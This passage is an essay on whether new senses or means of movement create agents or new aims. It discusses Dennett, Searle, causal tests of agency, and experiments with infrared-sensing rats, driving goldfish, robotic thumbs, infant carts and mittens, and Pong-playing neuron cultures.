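Moreno and Mossio would probably object that the boat doesn't make or repair its own parts. If its battery goes flat, the hull and motor remain and anybody can recharge it, whereas a starved bacterium eventually falls apart. This difference is real, but it isn't clear that norms begin only with self-repair. A machine that could replace its own worn bearings would have more at stake than the solar boat, and one that could rebuild its motor would have more still.

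Some stricter conditions have nothing to do with survival. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* distinguishes systems that merely react, systems that have memory but follow fixed rules, and systems whose rules change because of their own past activity. By this standard, only systems with changing rules could be agents, whatever they are made of. The solar boat would fail this test because it always responds to a low battery in the same way. It might pass if it learned from experience which parts of the river were in shade, although in this account passing isn't enough by itself to make something an agent.

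Self-maintenance is a plausible source of norms for a bacterium, which presumably has no wishes that could make anything matter to it. It is less plausible as the only source of norms in general. If the wind drops while the woman is sailing for pleasure, that is bad for her because she wanted to sail, even though it doesn't threaten her or her habit.

Whether the solar boat is an agent also depends on what we take the system to be. If the system is the electrical activity, a flat battery ends it, but if it is the hull and machinery, a flat battery does it little harm. Abel and colleagues argue that every part of the 2009 definition depends on such choices.

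## The view that agency depends on how a system is described

One way to choose between descriptions of a system is by how well they predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of belief and desire on this idea in *True Believers* (1981). An observer takes the *intentional stance* toward something by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. If this reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour, Dennett holds that it really has beliefs and desires, and that having them consists only in being predictable in this way.

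Suppose we overhear a woman on the phone repeating that the caller will be home with his boss within the hour, then asking him to buy some wine. We can predict that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. Dennett imagines a Martian physicist who predicts the same thing by calculating how every particle will move. The Martian is right but misses a pattern, which is that the wine would have arrived by almost any route. We are free to take the intentional stance toward anything, but how well it works is an objective fact. It works badly for a lectern, because we already know the lectern will stay put without saying that it wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is there now.

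### Dennett's thermostat

Dennett starts by granting a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, for example that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then decides this is too generous, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With a different sensor and effector, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. We can say only that when something is too low, the device does something that normally raises it.

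Dennett then imagines improving the device. He gives it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It can also choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. A controller that looks for shivering people and buys heating oil would be no use on a train. Eventually, only one interpretation of its internal states fits in practice, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett borrows a comparison with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which a short coded message may have several unrelated solutions but a long one is unlikely to have more than one.

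Every addition rules out a few more interpretations, so Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which real belief begins. Even for people, more than one interpretation is always possible in principle. He cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid people call water has a different chemical composition. Someone who swapped places with their double there would never notice, just as the bare thermostat can't tell a room from a water tank. Dennett concludes that people differ from thermostats enormously, but in degree rather than in kind.

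The additions also require a more complex interior. An eye is useless to the thermostat unless something inside can distinguish a shivering person from a flapping curtain and combine that with the temperature reading. Dennett says that adding ten per cent more inputs or possible movements tends to make a system's insides more complex by orders of magnitude. If a device has 100 on/off sensors, for example, adding ten more multiplies the number of possible combinations of readings by 1,024. No table could list a response to each combination, so the device needs some general way of representing its situation. The new machinery inside the improved thermostat therefore accounts for much of what brings it closer to having beliefs.

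Throughout the example, the device's job is to keep the room warm. Buying fuel and checking for draughts are new instrumental aims that serve the old one, so the additions expand what the device can do and gradually make it more of an agent without giving it a new final aim. But Dennett chose the additions with heating in mind, so this isn't evidence that new senses don't change aims. With an eye, the device might also see people shivering when the thermometer reads 21 degrees, and its old aim doesn't determine whether it should go by the thermometer or the people. Its old behaviour was consistent with aiming to keep the air warm and with aiming to keep people comfortable, much as the player's choices were consistent with different values for gold and pyrite.

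Dennett does think that one capability, language, affects what people want. He doubts that a creature without language could want a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy. Having to put a desire into words can also make it more specific. In his example, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. If the customer says forty, he now has some interest in getting exactly forty, if only because he said so. The general desire for food already existed, so most such desires are probably more specific versions of older ones.

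### Searle's robot

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle denied that a program could gain beliefs by acquiring eyes and limbs. He was arguing against the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands language. He imagines himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules that tell him which symbols to pass out in response to those that come in. He knows no Chinese and recognises the symbols by their shapes. The people outside are sending in questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

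According to the *robot reply*, which Searle heard at Yale, the computer doesn't understand because it has no contact with the world. If it controlled a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, it could see hamburgers as well as process the word for them, and would then understand. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He still only matches shapes, so the extra symbols from the camera don't add to his understanding. He concludes that the robot has no beliefs or desires and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

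We say that a door knows when to open or that a thermostat perceives the temperature. Searle's explanation is that "our tools are extensions of our purposes", so we naturally talk as if they had purposes themselves. The self-steering boat fits this explanation well, since it keeps to a heading the woman chose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the distinction he relies on, between meaning that is intrinsic to a mind and meaning that exists only for an observer, as with words on a page. Searle also objects that if thermostats have beliefs, then minds are everywhere and we can no longer distinguish a mind from a liver. Dennett could reply that the intentional stance helps us predict a great deal of what people do, but almost nothing about livers.

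One common answer to Searle is that the man is only part of a larger system, which does understand Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, making him the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. But there might then be two minds in his head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a robot with Searle inside it. Asked in Chinese what it sees, the robot says it sees an old friend. When we phone Searle and ask him the same question in English, he complains about the same four walls. The different answers suggest that if anybody is replying in Chinese, it isn't Searle.

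The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the robot reply more directly. He argued in 1980 that a computer's symbols could have meaning if they had the right causal connections to the world, and that a man passing symbols back and forth was the wrong connection. Searle had shown only that one kind of connection fails. This is a good objection, though nobody could say what the right connections were. The philosopher Tim Crane thought that if Searle memorised the rules and then went out and acted among Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. That is plausible, but Searle already has a mind that can learn, so it doesn't show that sensors and limbs would produce understanding in something that had none. The psychologist Stevan Harnad thinks that symbols need a connection to the world through sensing and movement, but that even a robot with this connection would lack the feeling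 of understanding.

Searle's argument is about *intentionality*, the property that beliefs, desires and intentions have of being about something. If he is right, and only a being with intentions can be an agent, then adding a camera or motor can't make a programmed computer an agent. But steering outcomes toward an aim may require less than intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the robot goes on a rampage and smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, obliviously follows his rules. He isn't guilty, because he isn't the agent. People trying to stop the robot would want to know whether it goes around barriers and what it heads for next, and these questions have answers whether or not the robot understands anything.

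The rampage also challenges the idea that a machine's purposes are always borrowed, since neither Searle nor the robot's builders wanted it. Searle could say that the robot therefore has no purpose, only a tendency to smash things. In the terms used so far, he would accept that the robot has a direction but deny that it has an aim. His argument supports that denial only if an aim has to mean something to the system that has it.

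### Bohr's stick

Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is an agent depends on four prior choices, which they call a reference frame. We have to choose a boundary around the system, a set of causal variables for deciding where its actions come from, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

Each choice can affect the answer. If a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we could describe falling over as the wall's action, although it seems better to look for the source in the ball and its operator. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that temperature as its goal, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need a further principle to exclude such goals, and Abel and colleagues mention Dennett's, which is to ask how useful the description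 is. Whether a working thermostat adapts also depends on how we describe it. Its output changes with the temperature, but it follows the same rule all year, so it adapts only if we count changes in output.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because our reason for asking whether something is an agent can make one frame better than another. Speed is also relative to a frame. A boat moving at four knots through the water may be moving at two knots past the bank. Both figures are correct, but a sailor who wants to know when she will arrive needs the second. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a way to choose a frame.

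The choice of boundary matters most for new equipment, as Bohr's example of the person with a stick suggests. When she uses the stick to feel her way across a dark barn, it is natural to count it as part of her. If she stops to feel the stick for cracks, it becomes one of the things she is examining. With the boundary at her skin, picking up the stick changes her surroundings and the results of her arm movements, but gives her no new parts. If the boundary includes the stick, the system has a longer arm. For a learning program, the boundary could include the whole neural network or only its last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a proof by Nan Jiang that even the best policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

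Whether something is a new capability depends partly on where we draw the system's boundary. When the neighbour gave away his boat, the woman gained a way to cross the river, but the two of them together already had one. The change in her reach depends less on the boundary. If we measure her empowerment from her muscles to her eyes, the boat adds one bit whether we count it as part of her or as part of the river.

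But the boundary should stay the same before and after the change. Latour's gunman seems to become a new agent because we start with a boundary around the man and end with one around the man and his gun. If we keep the boundary around the man, there is one agent throughout, who gains an easier way to kill. Moving the boundary can't make the man and gun together an agent, though they may still be one for some other reason.

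In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) suggests that the line between an agent's actions and its observations can also move as the agent gains control and understanding. On her first day in the boat, the woman pushes the tiller and watches what happens to the heading. By the end of the summer, she just turns east. Her equipment is the same, but the change in heading is now part of her action instead of something she observes.

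### Reversing the rudder

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test for agency. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't do anything different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

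The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left its chance is 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, going left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and switches to the left passes the test.

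We can run the same test on the boat by reversing the connection to its rudder. When a gust pushes the bow from 90 degrees to 97, the steering device turns the rudder as before, but this now swings the bow to 101. The device keeps correcting the wrong way until the boat is heading west, and the parcel comes back to the woman's bank. If she were steering, she would soon notice the problem and push the tiller the other way. She passes the test and the device fails, although both could hold a course before the change.

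Kenton and colleagues reach the same result for a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known the heater would do this, they would have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. This resembles Searle's remark that tools extend our purposes, but it includes a test. The test may also apply to bacteria. In Horibe and Suzuki's example, the response of *E. coli* to warmth weakened over generations when it stopped being useful. The lineage adapted, so by this test it is a better candidate for an agent than a single cell with a fixed response.

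A new capability could make the steering device pass the causal test by itself. Suppose the woman adds a memory that records whether each turn of the rudder reduced the error, and a rule that reverses the steering if the error keeps growing. After a few bad turns, the device corrects itself and heads east again. It is now an agent by the causal test, but its direction is still 90 degrees, so a new agent need not have a new direction.

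One could object that the improved device still follows a fixed rule, just a longer one that takes its past readings into account. Whether its policy has changed depends on how much of its workings we count as the policy. Ryan Carey raised a related problem in a comment on zac_kenton (2022), the post announcing the paper. The definition works well if a model already separates the policy from everything else, but a physical system doesn't come with that separation. Kenton and colleagues partly answer this by using repeated trials. If the mouse can learn only between trials, its policy is whatever stays the same during a trial. This is harder to apply to a boat that relearns how to steer halfway across a river.

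### Which variables to include

The test also depends on which variables are in the model. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden. In that model, mending the sprinkler would create an agent, like the implant for the paralysed person. In a model that includes the rest of his life, the repair gives an existing agent one more way to act. The larger model is better for deciding whether the repair created an agent, because it includes what he could already do.

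Even the number of agents can depend on which variables a model includes. Some learning programs consist of an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. When the model includes every variable, Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents, an actor that chooses actions based on the critic's predictions and a critic that tries to predict accurately. When the model includes fewer variables, the procedure finds a single agent pursuing reward. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure also makes a mistake when a person and a robot have exactly the same utility, because it assigns all their decisions to one agent.

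Kenton and colleagues also give a test for final aims, which makes the boat and bridge example more precise. To find out whether an agent values something for its own sake, we cut that thing off from its further effects and see whether the agent still adapts to changes in how it comes about. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means. The bridge cuts sailing off from its effect in the same way, because the woman can now see her friend without sailing. Suppose the good wind then moves from the morning to the evening. If she starts sailing in the evening, sailing is a final aim. If she doesn't, it was probably only a way to get across.

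This test can also give the wrong result if the model leaves out a variable. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that it will give correct readings. In a model that includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, correct readings are the goal. If the model leaves out the readings, the thermometer itself appears to be the goal. Similarly, someone who recorded the woman's sailing but not her visits would conclude that she sailed for its own sake, even if she cared only about her friend. An experimenter who gives an animal a new sense could make the same mistake by recording how the animal uses that sense but not the food, safety or company it was already trying to get.

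## Experiments that gave animals, infants, adults and cultured neurons new senses or movements

Most researchers who give an animal a new sense or way of moving also reward the animal for using it, usually with food or water. This makes it easy to measure how well the animal learns. But the animal already wanted the food or water, so researchers can learn little from its success about whether it has come to want anything new.

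### Rats with an infrared sense

Rats can't normally see infrared light. In *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis* (2013), Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis gave six adult rats a way to detect it. They first kept the rats short of water and trained them in a round chamber with three water ports. On each trial a visible lamp lit at one port, and a rat that poked its nose into that port got a drink. Once the rats chose correctly on more than 70% of trials, the researchers fixed an infrared detector to each rat's head and put electrodes in the part of its brain that receives signals from the whiskers. The stronger the infrared light at the detector, the faster the electrodes pulsed. Infrared lamps then gradually replaced the visible ones.

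At first the rats poked the ports at random and sometimes scratched their faces, as if something had brushed their whiskers. They took 26 days on average to get back above 70% correct, and eventually improved from 41% to 93%. They also began to sweep their heads from side to side to find where the signal was strongest, which nobody had trained them to do.

Thirst is enough to explain the head-sweeping, because an infrared lamp marked where the rats could get water. The experiment shows that an adult brain can learn to use a sense it did not grow up with. It didn't test whether the rats also came to want to find infrared light, because they never had a chance to look for it when they weren't thirsty.

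In another part of the study, involving 11 sessions with two of the rats, the researchers sometimes turned on the infrared lamp but left the electrodes off. The rats' score fell from 69% to 8%. Random poking would have been right about a third of the time, but on most of these trials the rats didn't poke at all. They were presumably still thirsty but couldn't tell that a trial had begun. An aim can therefore survive the loss of a sensor even when the behaviour that served it stops.

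In *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function*, Thomson, Zea and colleagues (2017) sent the infrared signals to the visual part of the brain instead. Rats that had already trained on a visual version of the task typically learned the infrared version on the first day, while rats with electrodes in the touch area had needed about four days. The visually trained rats already knew what to do when a light came on, so they only had to apply it to infrared light.

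### Goldfish on wheels

In *From fish out of water to new insights on navigation mechanisms* (2021), Givon, Samina and colleagues trained six goldfish to drive a wheeled platform. Each fish swam in a small tank on the platform, with a camera overhead. When the fish was near a wall of the tank and facing outward, motors moved the platform in that direction. The room was about three metres by four, and the fish could see a pink board on its wall. Each time the platform touched the board, an experimenter dropped a food pellet into the water. The fish usually got no other food between sessions.

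The fish wandered at first, but with training they reached the pink board more often and by more direct routes. They could find it from new starting points, and they ignored boards of other colours. When the researchers moved the pink board to the opposite wall, a fish drove to the old place several times from different angles before it headed for the board, though it could see the board from anywhere in the room. By the third trial it went straight to the new place.

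The fish probably treated the pink board only as a sign of food. It kept visiting a bare wall, which it would have had little reason to do if it had come to want the board for its own sake. It seems to have gone first to where it had found food before, and tried the board when that failed.

In *Whole Body Motor Adaptation in Goldfish Using Fish Operated Vehicle*, Liu, Givon and colleagues (2025) changed the steering so that the platform moved 45 degrees to the right of where the fish was facing. Eight of 12 fish completed the basic training. Over 15 sessions with the new steering, their median error in direction fell from about 11 degrees to almost zero, and their successes rose from 1.9 to 3.4 out of six trials. When the researchers restored the normal steering, the fish at first erred by about 6 degrees the other way, although this estimate is uncertain enough that the true error could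 have been zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fish had learned to anticipate the altered steering.

The fish changed their policy when their actions began to have different effects, so they are agents by Kenton and colleagues' test, unlike the boat's simple steering device. But goldfish can already swim toward food, so they were agents before they drove the platform. The platform let them look for food in a new place, and the altered steering made them find a new way to do so.

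### An extra thumb and a sense of north

Researchers can ask people what they want, which makes people easier to study in one respect. Kieliba, Clode and colleagues (2021) trained 20 adults for five days to use a robotic thumb worn on the little-finger side of the right hand (*Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation*). Pressing down with the right big toe pulled the thumb across the palm, and pressing with the left big toe pulled it up toward the fingers.

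The participants got better at every training task, such as picking up several objects at once. They also got better at touching the robotic thumb to their fingertips while blindfolded, and they could build a tower of wooden blocks about as well while doing mental arithmetic as without it. A control group of 11 people wore a thumb that could not move and found ways to do the tasks with five fingers. After five days, the working thumb had extended what people could do only on tasks where it could hold something and free the other fingers. On the other tasks, the control group did better.

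People in the trained group also reported a stronger sense of "agency" over the thumb, meaning the feeling that they were controlling it. This was one of four measures of how far the thumb felt like part of their body. This feeling doesn't imply that a new agent has appeared. Brain scans showed that the activity patterns for the five natural fingers had become less distinct from one another, even though nobody wore the thumb in the scanner. Learning a skill can change how the brain represents a hand without changing what the person wants to do with it.

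How long people wore the thumb outside the laboratory, where they could use it as they liked, is weak evidence that they gained a new aim. The researchers had encouraged them to wear it, and the control group wore its motionless thumb for about as long, roughly four hours a day in all. Following instructions explains this better than a liking for the thumb does. Curiosity can also explain some use. *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device* describes a week-long exhibition where many visitors each tried the thumb for a short time. They presumably already liked trying new things before they arrived.

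Other adults have gained a sense of direction from a belt that vibrates on whichever side of the waist faces magnetic north, so the vibration moves around the body as the wearer turns. In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, König and colleagues (2016) had people train with the belt for seven weeks in their everyday surroundings. Early in the training, recordings of the brain's electrical activity showed changes in sleep that could accompany learning a skill. Brain scans showed activity in areas involved in sensation, movement and navigation, and the wearers' perception also changed.

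Evidence that the belt helped people find their way came later. According to *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, earlier studies found differences in perception and brain activity but no significant improvement in behaviour. The newer study found an improvement in people who trained with the belt for six weeks and then wore it while they explored a virtual environment. In a previous experiment, it had not been enough to wear the belt without the training, or to train and then explore without the belt.

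The belt can therefore change how someone experiences her surroundings before it measurably improves her navigation. She might also come to enjoy knowing where north is when she has nowhere to go, much as Harbisson came to enjoy clothes that sounded good. But she could experience a street differently and still walk down it for the same reasons as before. To learn whether her reasons had changed, the researchers would have to ask about them as well as her perceptions, and find out whether she would wear the belt on a walk she already knew well.

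### Infants who drive before they can crawl

Infants may be a better place to look for new aims, because many of their aims are still forming. One possible new aim is to keep away from a drop. Infants can see depth long before they are wary of it, and the wariness usually develops after they start to move around by themselves.

In *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights*, Audun Dahl and colleagues (2013) tested whether moving around makes infants wary of heights. They randomly assigned infants who couldn't yet crawl either to practise driving a small powered cart or to a control group. They later lowered the infants toward a glass surface over a deep drop, known as a visual cliff, and measured changes in their heart rate. The drivers showed more wariness than the control group. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the difference came from age, or from a trait that makes some infants both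 crawl early and dislike heights.

*The role of locomotion in psychological development* sets out an explanation, proposed by the psychologists Bennett Bertenthal and Joseph Campos, for why infants who move themselves become wary of drops. It depends on *visual proprioception*, the sense of one's own movement that comes from the way the scene flows past. This sense can mislead a passenger in a stationary train, who feels that she is moving when the train beside hers pulls out. An infant who moves herself learns to use the flow at the edges of her vision to keep steady. At the edge of a drop, she feels unsteady because the nearby surfaces that normally provide this flow are missing. Dahl and colleagues found that the infant drivers had better visual proprioception, and that it statistically accounted for the link between driving and wariness.

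The explanation doesn't depend on the infant having fallen. It may also explain why driving a cart can have the same effect as crawling, though it demands very little balance. *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?* suggests that infants pay more attention to their surroundings when they control the movement, and that a cart leaves them more attention to spare because it is easy to drive.

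This is the strongest evidence so far that a new power of movement can change what a creature tends toward or away from. A faster heartbeat is not an action, but in a second experiment Dahl and colleagues found that crawling infants' visual proprioception predicted whether they would go down onto the deep side. An infant who avoids a drop she would have ignored a month earlier has a new direction, at least in a narrow sense.

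Whether the infant also has a new final aim depends on whether she already disliked feeling unsteady before she drove. If she did, she is avoiding the drop for an old reason, and driving only taught her that drops make her feel unsteady. Newborns fling out their arms and often cry when their support suddenly gives way. This is a reflex, so it doesn't prove that they have an aim, but it suggests that the dislike comes before crawling. Researchers could test this by gently tilting infants who have never moved around by themselves. If they object as much as infants who have driven, the dislike doesn't come from driving.

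### Mittens that pick up toys

Three-month-olds often look at toys they can't yet pick up. Amy Needham and colleagues (2002) gave infants of this age mittens with palms that stuck to the edges of toys, so a swipe could lift a toy off the table. After about two weeks of short play sessions, these infants explored objects more than infants who had not worn the mittens.

*Scaffolded reaching experiences encourage grasping activity in infants at high risk* describes several later studies with similar results. In one, infants who had used the mittens paid more attention to faces, which surprised the researchers. Looking at a face doesn't help an infant get a toy, so this doesn't look like a new means to an old end. But infants of this age already look at faces a good deal, and looking longer doesn't show that an infant would do anything to bring a face into view.

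Other researchers have doubted whether the mittens even improve reaching. *The sticky mittens paradigm*, a critical review, examines how valid and reliable the findings are. Reaching practice may help whether or not the toy sticks. In *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching*, one group of infants practised with sticky mittens and another with ordinary ones, for ten minutes a day over 14 days. Both groups came to reach more for toys they were looking at, but only the group with ordinary mittens did so significantly more than infants who had no practice.

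van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, ran a larger trial and published their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They divided 96 three-month-olds in the Swedish city of Uppsala into three groups. For two weeks, one group had daily sessions with sticky mittens, one had sessions of watching, and the third had no training. The mittens did not help the infants to reach successfully. Klaus Libertus, one of the researchers, had also worked on earlier studies that found benefits, so it would be hard to put this result down to hostility to the method.

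If the mittens don't reliably improve reaching, they are a poor basis for claims about how new abilities affect aims. Either way, researchers looking for a new aim would have to count attempts as well as successes, because an infant who had come to want toys more might swipe at them more often with bare hands and still miss.

### Infants who make a mobile move

Connecting an infant's foot to a mobile can give the infant control over something out of reach. In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) laid 16 infants aged three to four months under a mobile and tracked their feet. The mobile hung still for about two minutes, and then an experimenter turned it, taking care not to match the infant's movements. The researchers then used ribbons to connect one of the infant's feet to a sensor for up to six minutes, so that kicking turned the mobile and harder kicks turned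 it faster. Finally, they disconnected the foot, and the mobile hung still again.

The foot travelled an average of 6.4 metres in the first connected minute and 10.1 metres in each infant's most active minute. Picking out the most active minute raises the second average, but the foot still travelled 10.3 metres per minute after the researchers had disconnected it. One boy nearly doubled his rate after about 95 seconds, while another infant was still speeding up slowly after six minutes.

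Sloan and colleagues interpret these changes as the emergence of agency, which happens suddenly in some infants. They think pauses matter as much as kicks. An infant who kicked all the time couldn't rule out that something else was turning the mobile, but if the mobile stops whenever she does, she has evidence that she is the cause. Many of the infants alternated between short bursts of movement and short rests.

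The older explanation of such experiments is reinforcement. Infants like to see the mobile move, so they do more of whatever makes it move. Sloan and colleagues object that the infants moved their feet 34% less when the experimenter first turned the mobile. This is evidence against the idea that a moving mobile excites infants into kicking. Reinforcement requires the reward to follow the kick, so the result is weaker evidence against it. A rat that has never used a lever won't start pressing it because food arrives by itself.

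Agency also probably doesn't begin when infants learn to move the mobile. *Artificial intelligence detects awareness of functional relation with the environment*, a report on the same kind of experiment, defines agency as "action towards an end". By that definition, much younger infants seem to have it. In 1980 the psychologists Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer reported that newborns changed the timing of their sucking to hear their own mother's voice instead of another woman's. The ribbon gave the older infants something new to control, and some may have discovered suddenly that they controlled it, but they could probably already control some outcomes.

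If agency develops out of aimless movement, the change may come earlier. In *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, Fujihira and Taga (2023) note that spontaneous movements begin about seven and a half weeks into gestation, and say it is still unclear how these movements become organised into action.

In the last phase of the experiment, the infants could no longer move the mobile, but they kept kicking. Sloan and colleagues think they expected the mobile to respond and were trying to get the connection back. If so, the infants still aimed to move the mobile after losing the means to do it. But animals commonly repeat a rewarded action for a while after the reward stops, and may even do it more vigorously at first. A rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food stops still wants food, and its persistence doesn't show that it now wants to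 press the lever for its own sake. The phase after disconnection lasted only 96 seconds on average, too short to tell a lasting aim from this kind of persistence. All the infants also went through the phases in the same order, so they may have kicked more partly because they were getting restless.

Even if the infants were trying to move the mobile, they might have wanted either to see it turn or to turn it themselves. The experimenter turned it for them only at the start, before any infant had found out that kicking could move it. Turning it for them again after they had learned to control it could have distinguished the two motives. An infant who only wanted to watch could have lain still, while one who wanted to cause the movement might have kept kicking or got upset.

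### Neurons that played Pong

A layer of neurons in a dish is the closest of these cases to a system with no aim of its own. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) grew cultures of about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human ones on plates of electrodes. They connected the cultures to a version of the arcade game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to meet a ball. Eight electrodes signalled where the ball was. Activity in some parts of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.

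If the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered a short, regular burst of stimulation. If it missed, the culture got four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then set off in a random direction. The researchers compared 239 sessions from 20 cultures with several controls, including plates with no cells and a paddle driven by random noise. Only the cultures that received information about the ball as they played had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes of a session than in the first five. The human cultures did worse than the empty plates at first but better by the end.

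A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback after a miss. Some cultures got unpredictable stimulation, as before. Others got silence instead, and a third group got no feedback at all, so the ball bounced and play continued. Only the cultures that got unpredictable stimulation improved over time, although the others also received signals about the ball's position.

Kagan and colleagues explain this by the *free energy principle*, the theory that any self-organising system acts to keep its sensory input predictable. On this account, the culture learns to hit the ball because hits prevent unpredictable stimulation. They also mention a more mechanical explanation, in which regular bursts stabilise the connections between neurons and irregular ones disrupt them. Patterns of activity that led to a hit would then tend to last even if the culture sought nothing.

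One of Kagan and colleagues' results fits the first explanation poorly. Silence after a miss left the cultures' activity more disordered than unpredictable stimulation did, yet the cultures that got silence learned less. Kagan and colleagues say their results support the theory but don't settle the matter.

The experimenters counted hitting the ball as success, so they gave the culture regular bursts for a hit and noise for a miss. If either explanation is right, the culture should learn to miss when the two are swapped. Its direction, if it had one, was toward predictable stimulation or stable activity, and only the experimenters wanted it to play Pong well. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge something like this when they describe the behaviour as "externally defined".

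The title of their paper provoked the most criticism. They define sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which requires much less than the ability to feel pain or pleasure. Fuat Balci and colleagues (2023), in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, objected that the experiment didn't justify such terms. Much of this dispute is about what the words mean, so better scores wouldn't resolve it. *Playing Brains* discusses the ethical questions that would arise if the cultures had some form of sentience. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares the cultures with computer programs that learn by trial and error, but a culture could learn faster than a program and still have no aim of its own.

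Whether the electrodes created an agent depends on the account of agency. On the organisational account, they probably didn't, because the researchers feed the culture whether it wins or loses, so the game doesn't affect its survival. The culture would pass the causal test if it learned to play again after the researchers swapped the region that moves the paddle up with the one that moves it down.

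The electrodes turned activity that had no effect on the outside world into something like steering, but only because the cells could already learn. Human kidney cells connected to the same game did not improve. New sensors and effectors may be necessary for this sort of steering, but they are not sufficient.

### Removing the equipment or supplying the reward another way

None of these studies distinguishes a new final aim from a new means to food, comfort or novelty. The bridge in the boat example shows how researchers could try to tell them apart. They could remove the new capability and see whether the animal looks for another way to get the same result. They could also keep the capability, supply the old reward by another route, and see whether the animal still uses the capability.

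The neuroscientist Kelly Lambert, whose laboratory taught rats to drive small cars to a treat, has described an informal version of the second test. Three trained rats could either walk to the treat or turn away from it, run to the car and drive there, which took longer. Two of them took the car. Lambert suggests that they enjoyed the drive as well as the treat. She may be right, but three rats is a very small sample, and these had spent a long time learning that driving leads to treats, so they may have driven out of habit. Rats and many other animals will also work for some of their food when the same food is freely available beside them, which psychologists call *contrafreeloading*. One explanation is that working for food gives an animal useful information about where to find more, and this could also explain why the rats drove.

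A better test would separate these possibilities, and the goldfish would be good subjects. Researchers could let a trained fish eat all it wants before each session, stop giving it pellets at the pink board, watch what it does for several weeks, and then rotate the steering as Liu and colleagues did. The fish's behavior at each stage should depend on why it drives.

| Why the fish drives to the board | First sessions | Weeks later | After the steering changes |
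|---|---|---|---|
| For food | Soon stops | Does not drive there | Does not relearn |
| From habit | Carries on | Gradually stops | Makes the old movements and misses |
| For novelty | Carries on | Loses interest | Explores again for a while |
| For its own sake | Carries on | Carries on | Relearns the route |

The change in steering is useful because a fish can't correct its course by habit alone. If a well-fed fish learned a new way to steer to the board after weeks without a pellet there, neither food nor habit would explain it well. The researchers would have to count direct routes, since a fish that swims near the glass moves the platform whether it means to or not. They would also have to rule out comfort, so if the board's end of the room is darker, they should darken the other end too.

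They could then take away the wheeled platform and put the fish in a large pool with a pink board at one end. If it still swims to the board, it has kept a final aim that it acquired by driving and that no longer depends on the equipment. If it ignores the board but drives eagerly when it gets the platform back, it probably likes driving, which would be a new final aim that does depend on the equipment. Either aim could have begun as a way to get food, as the sailor's craving for the sea began with his wages.

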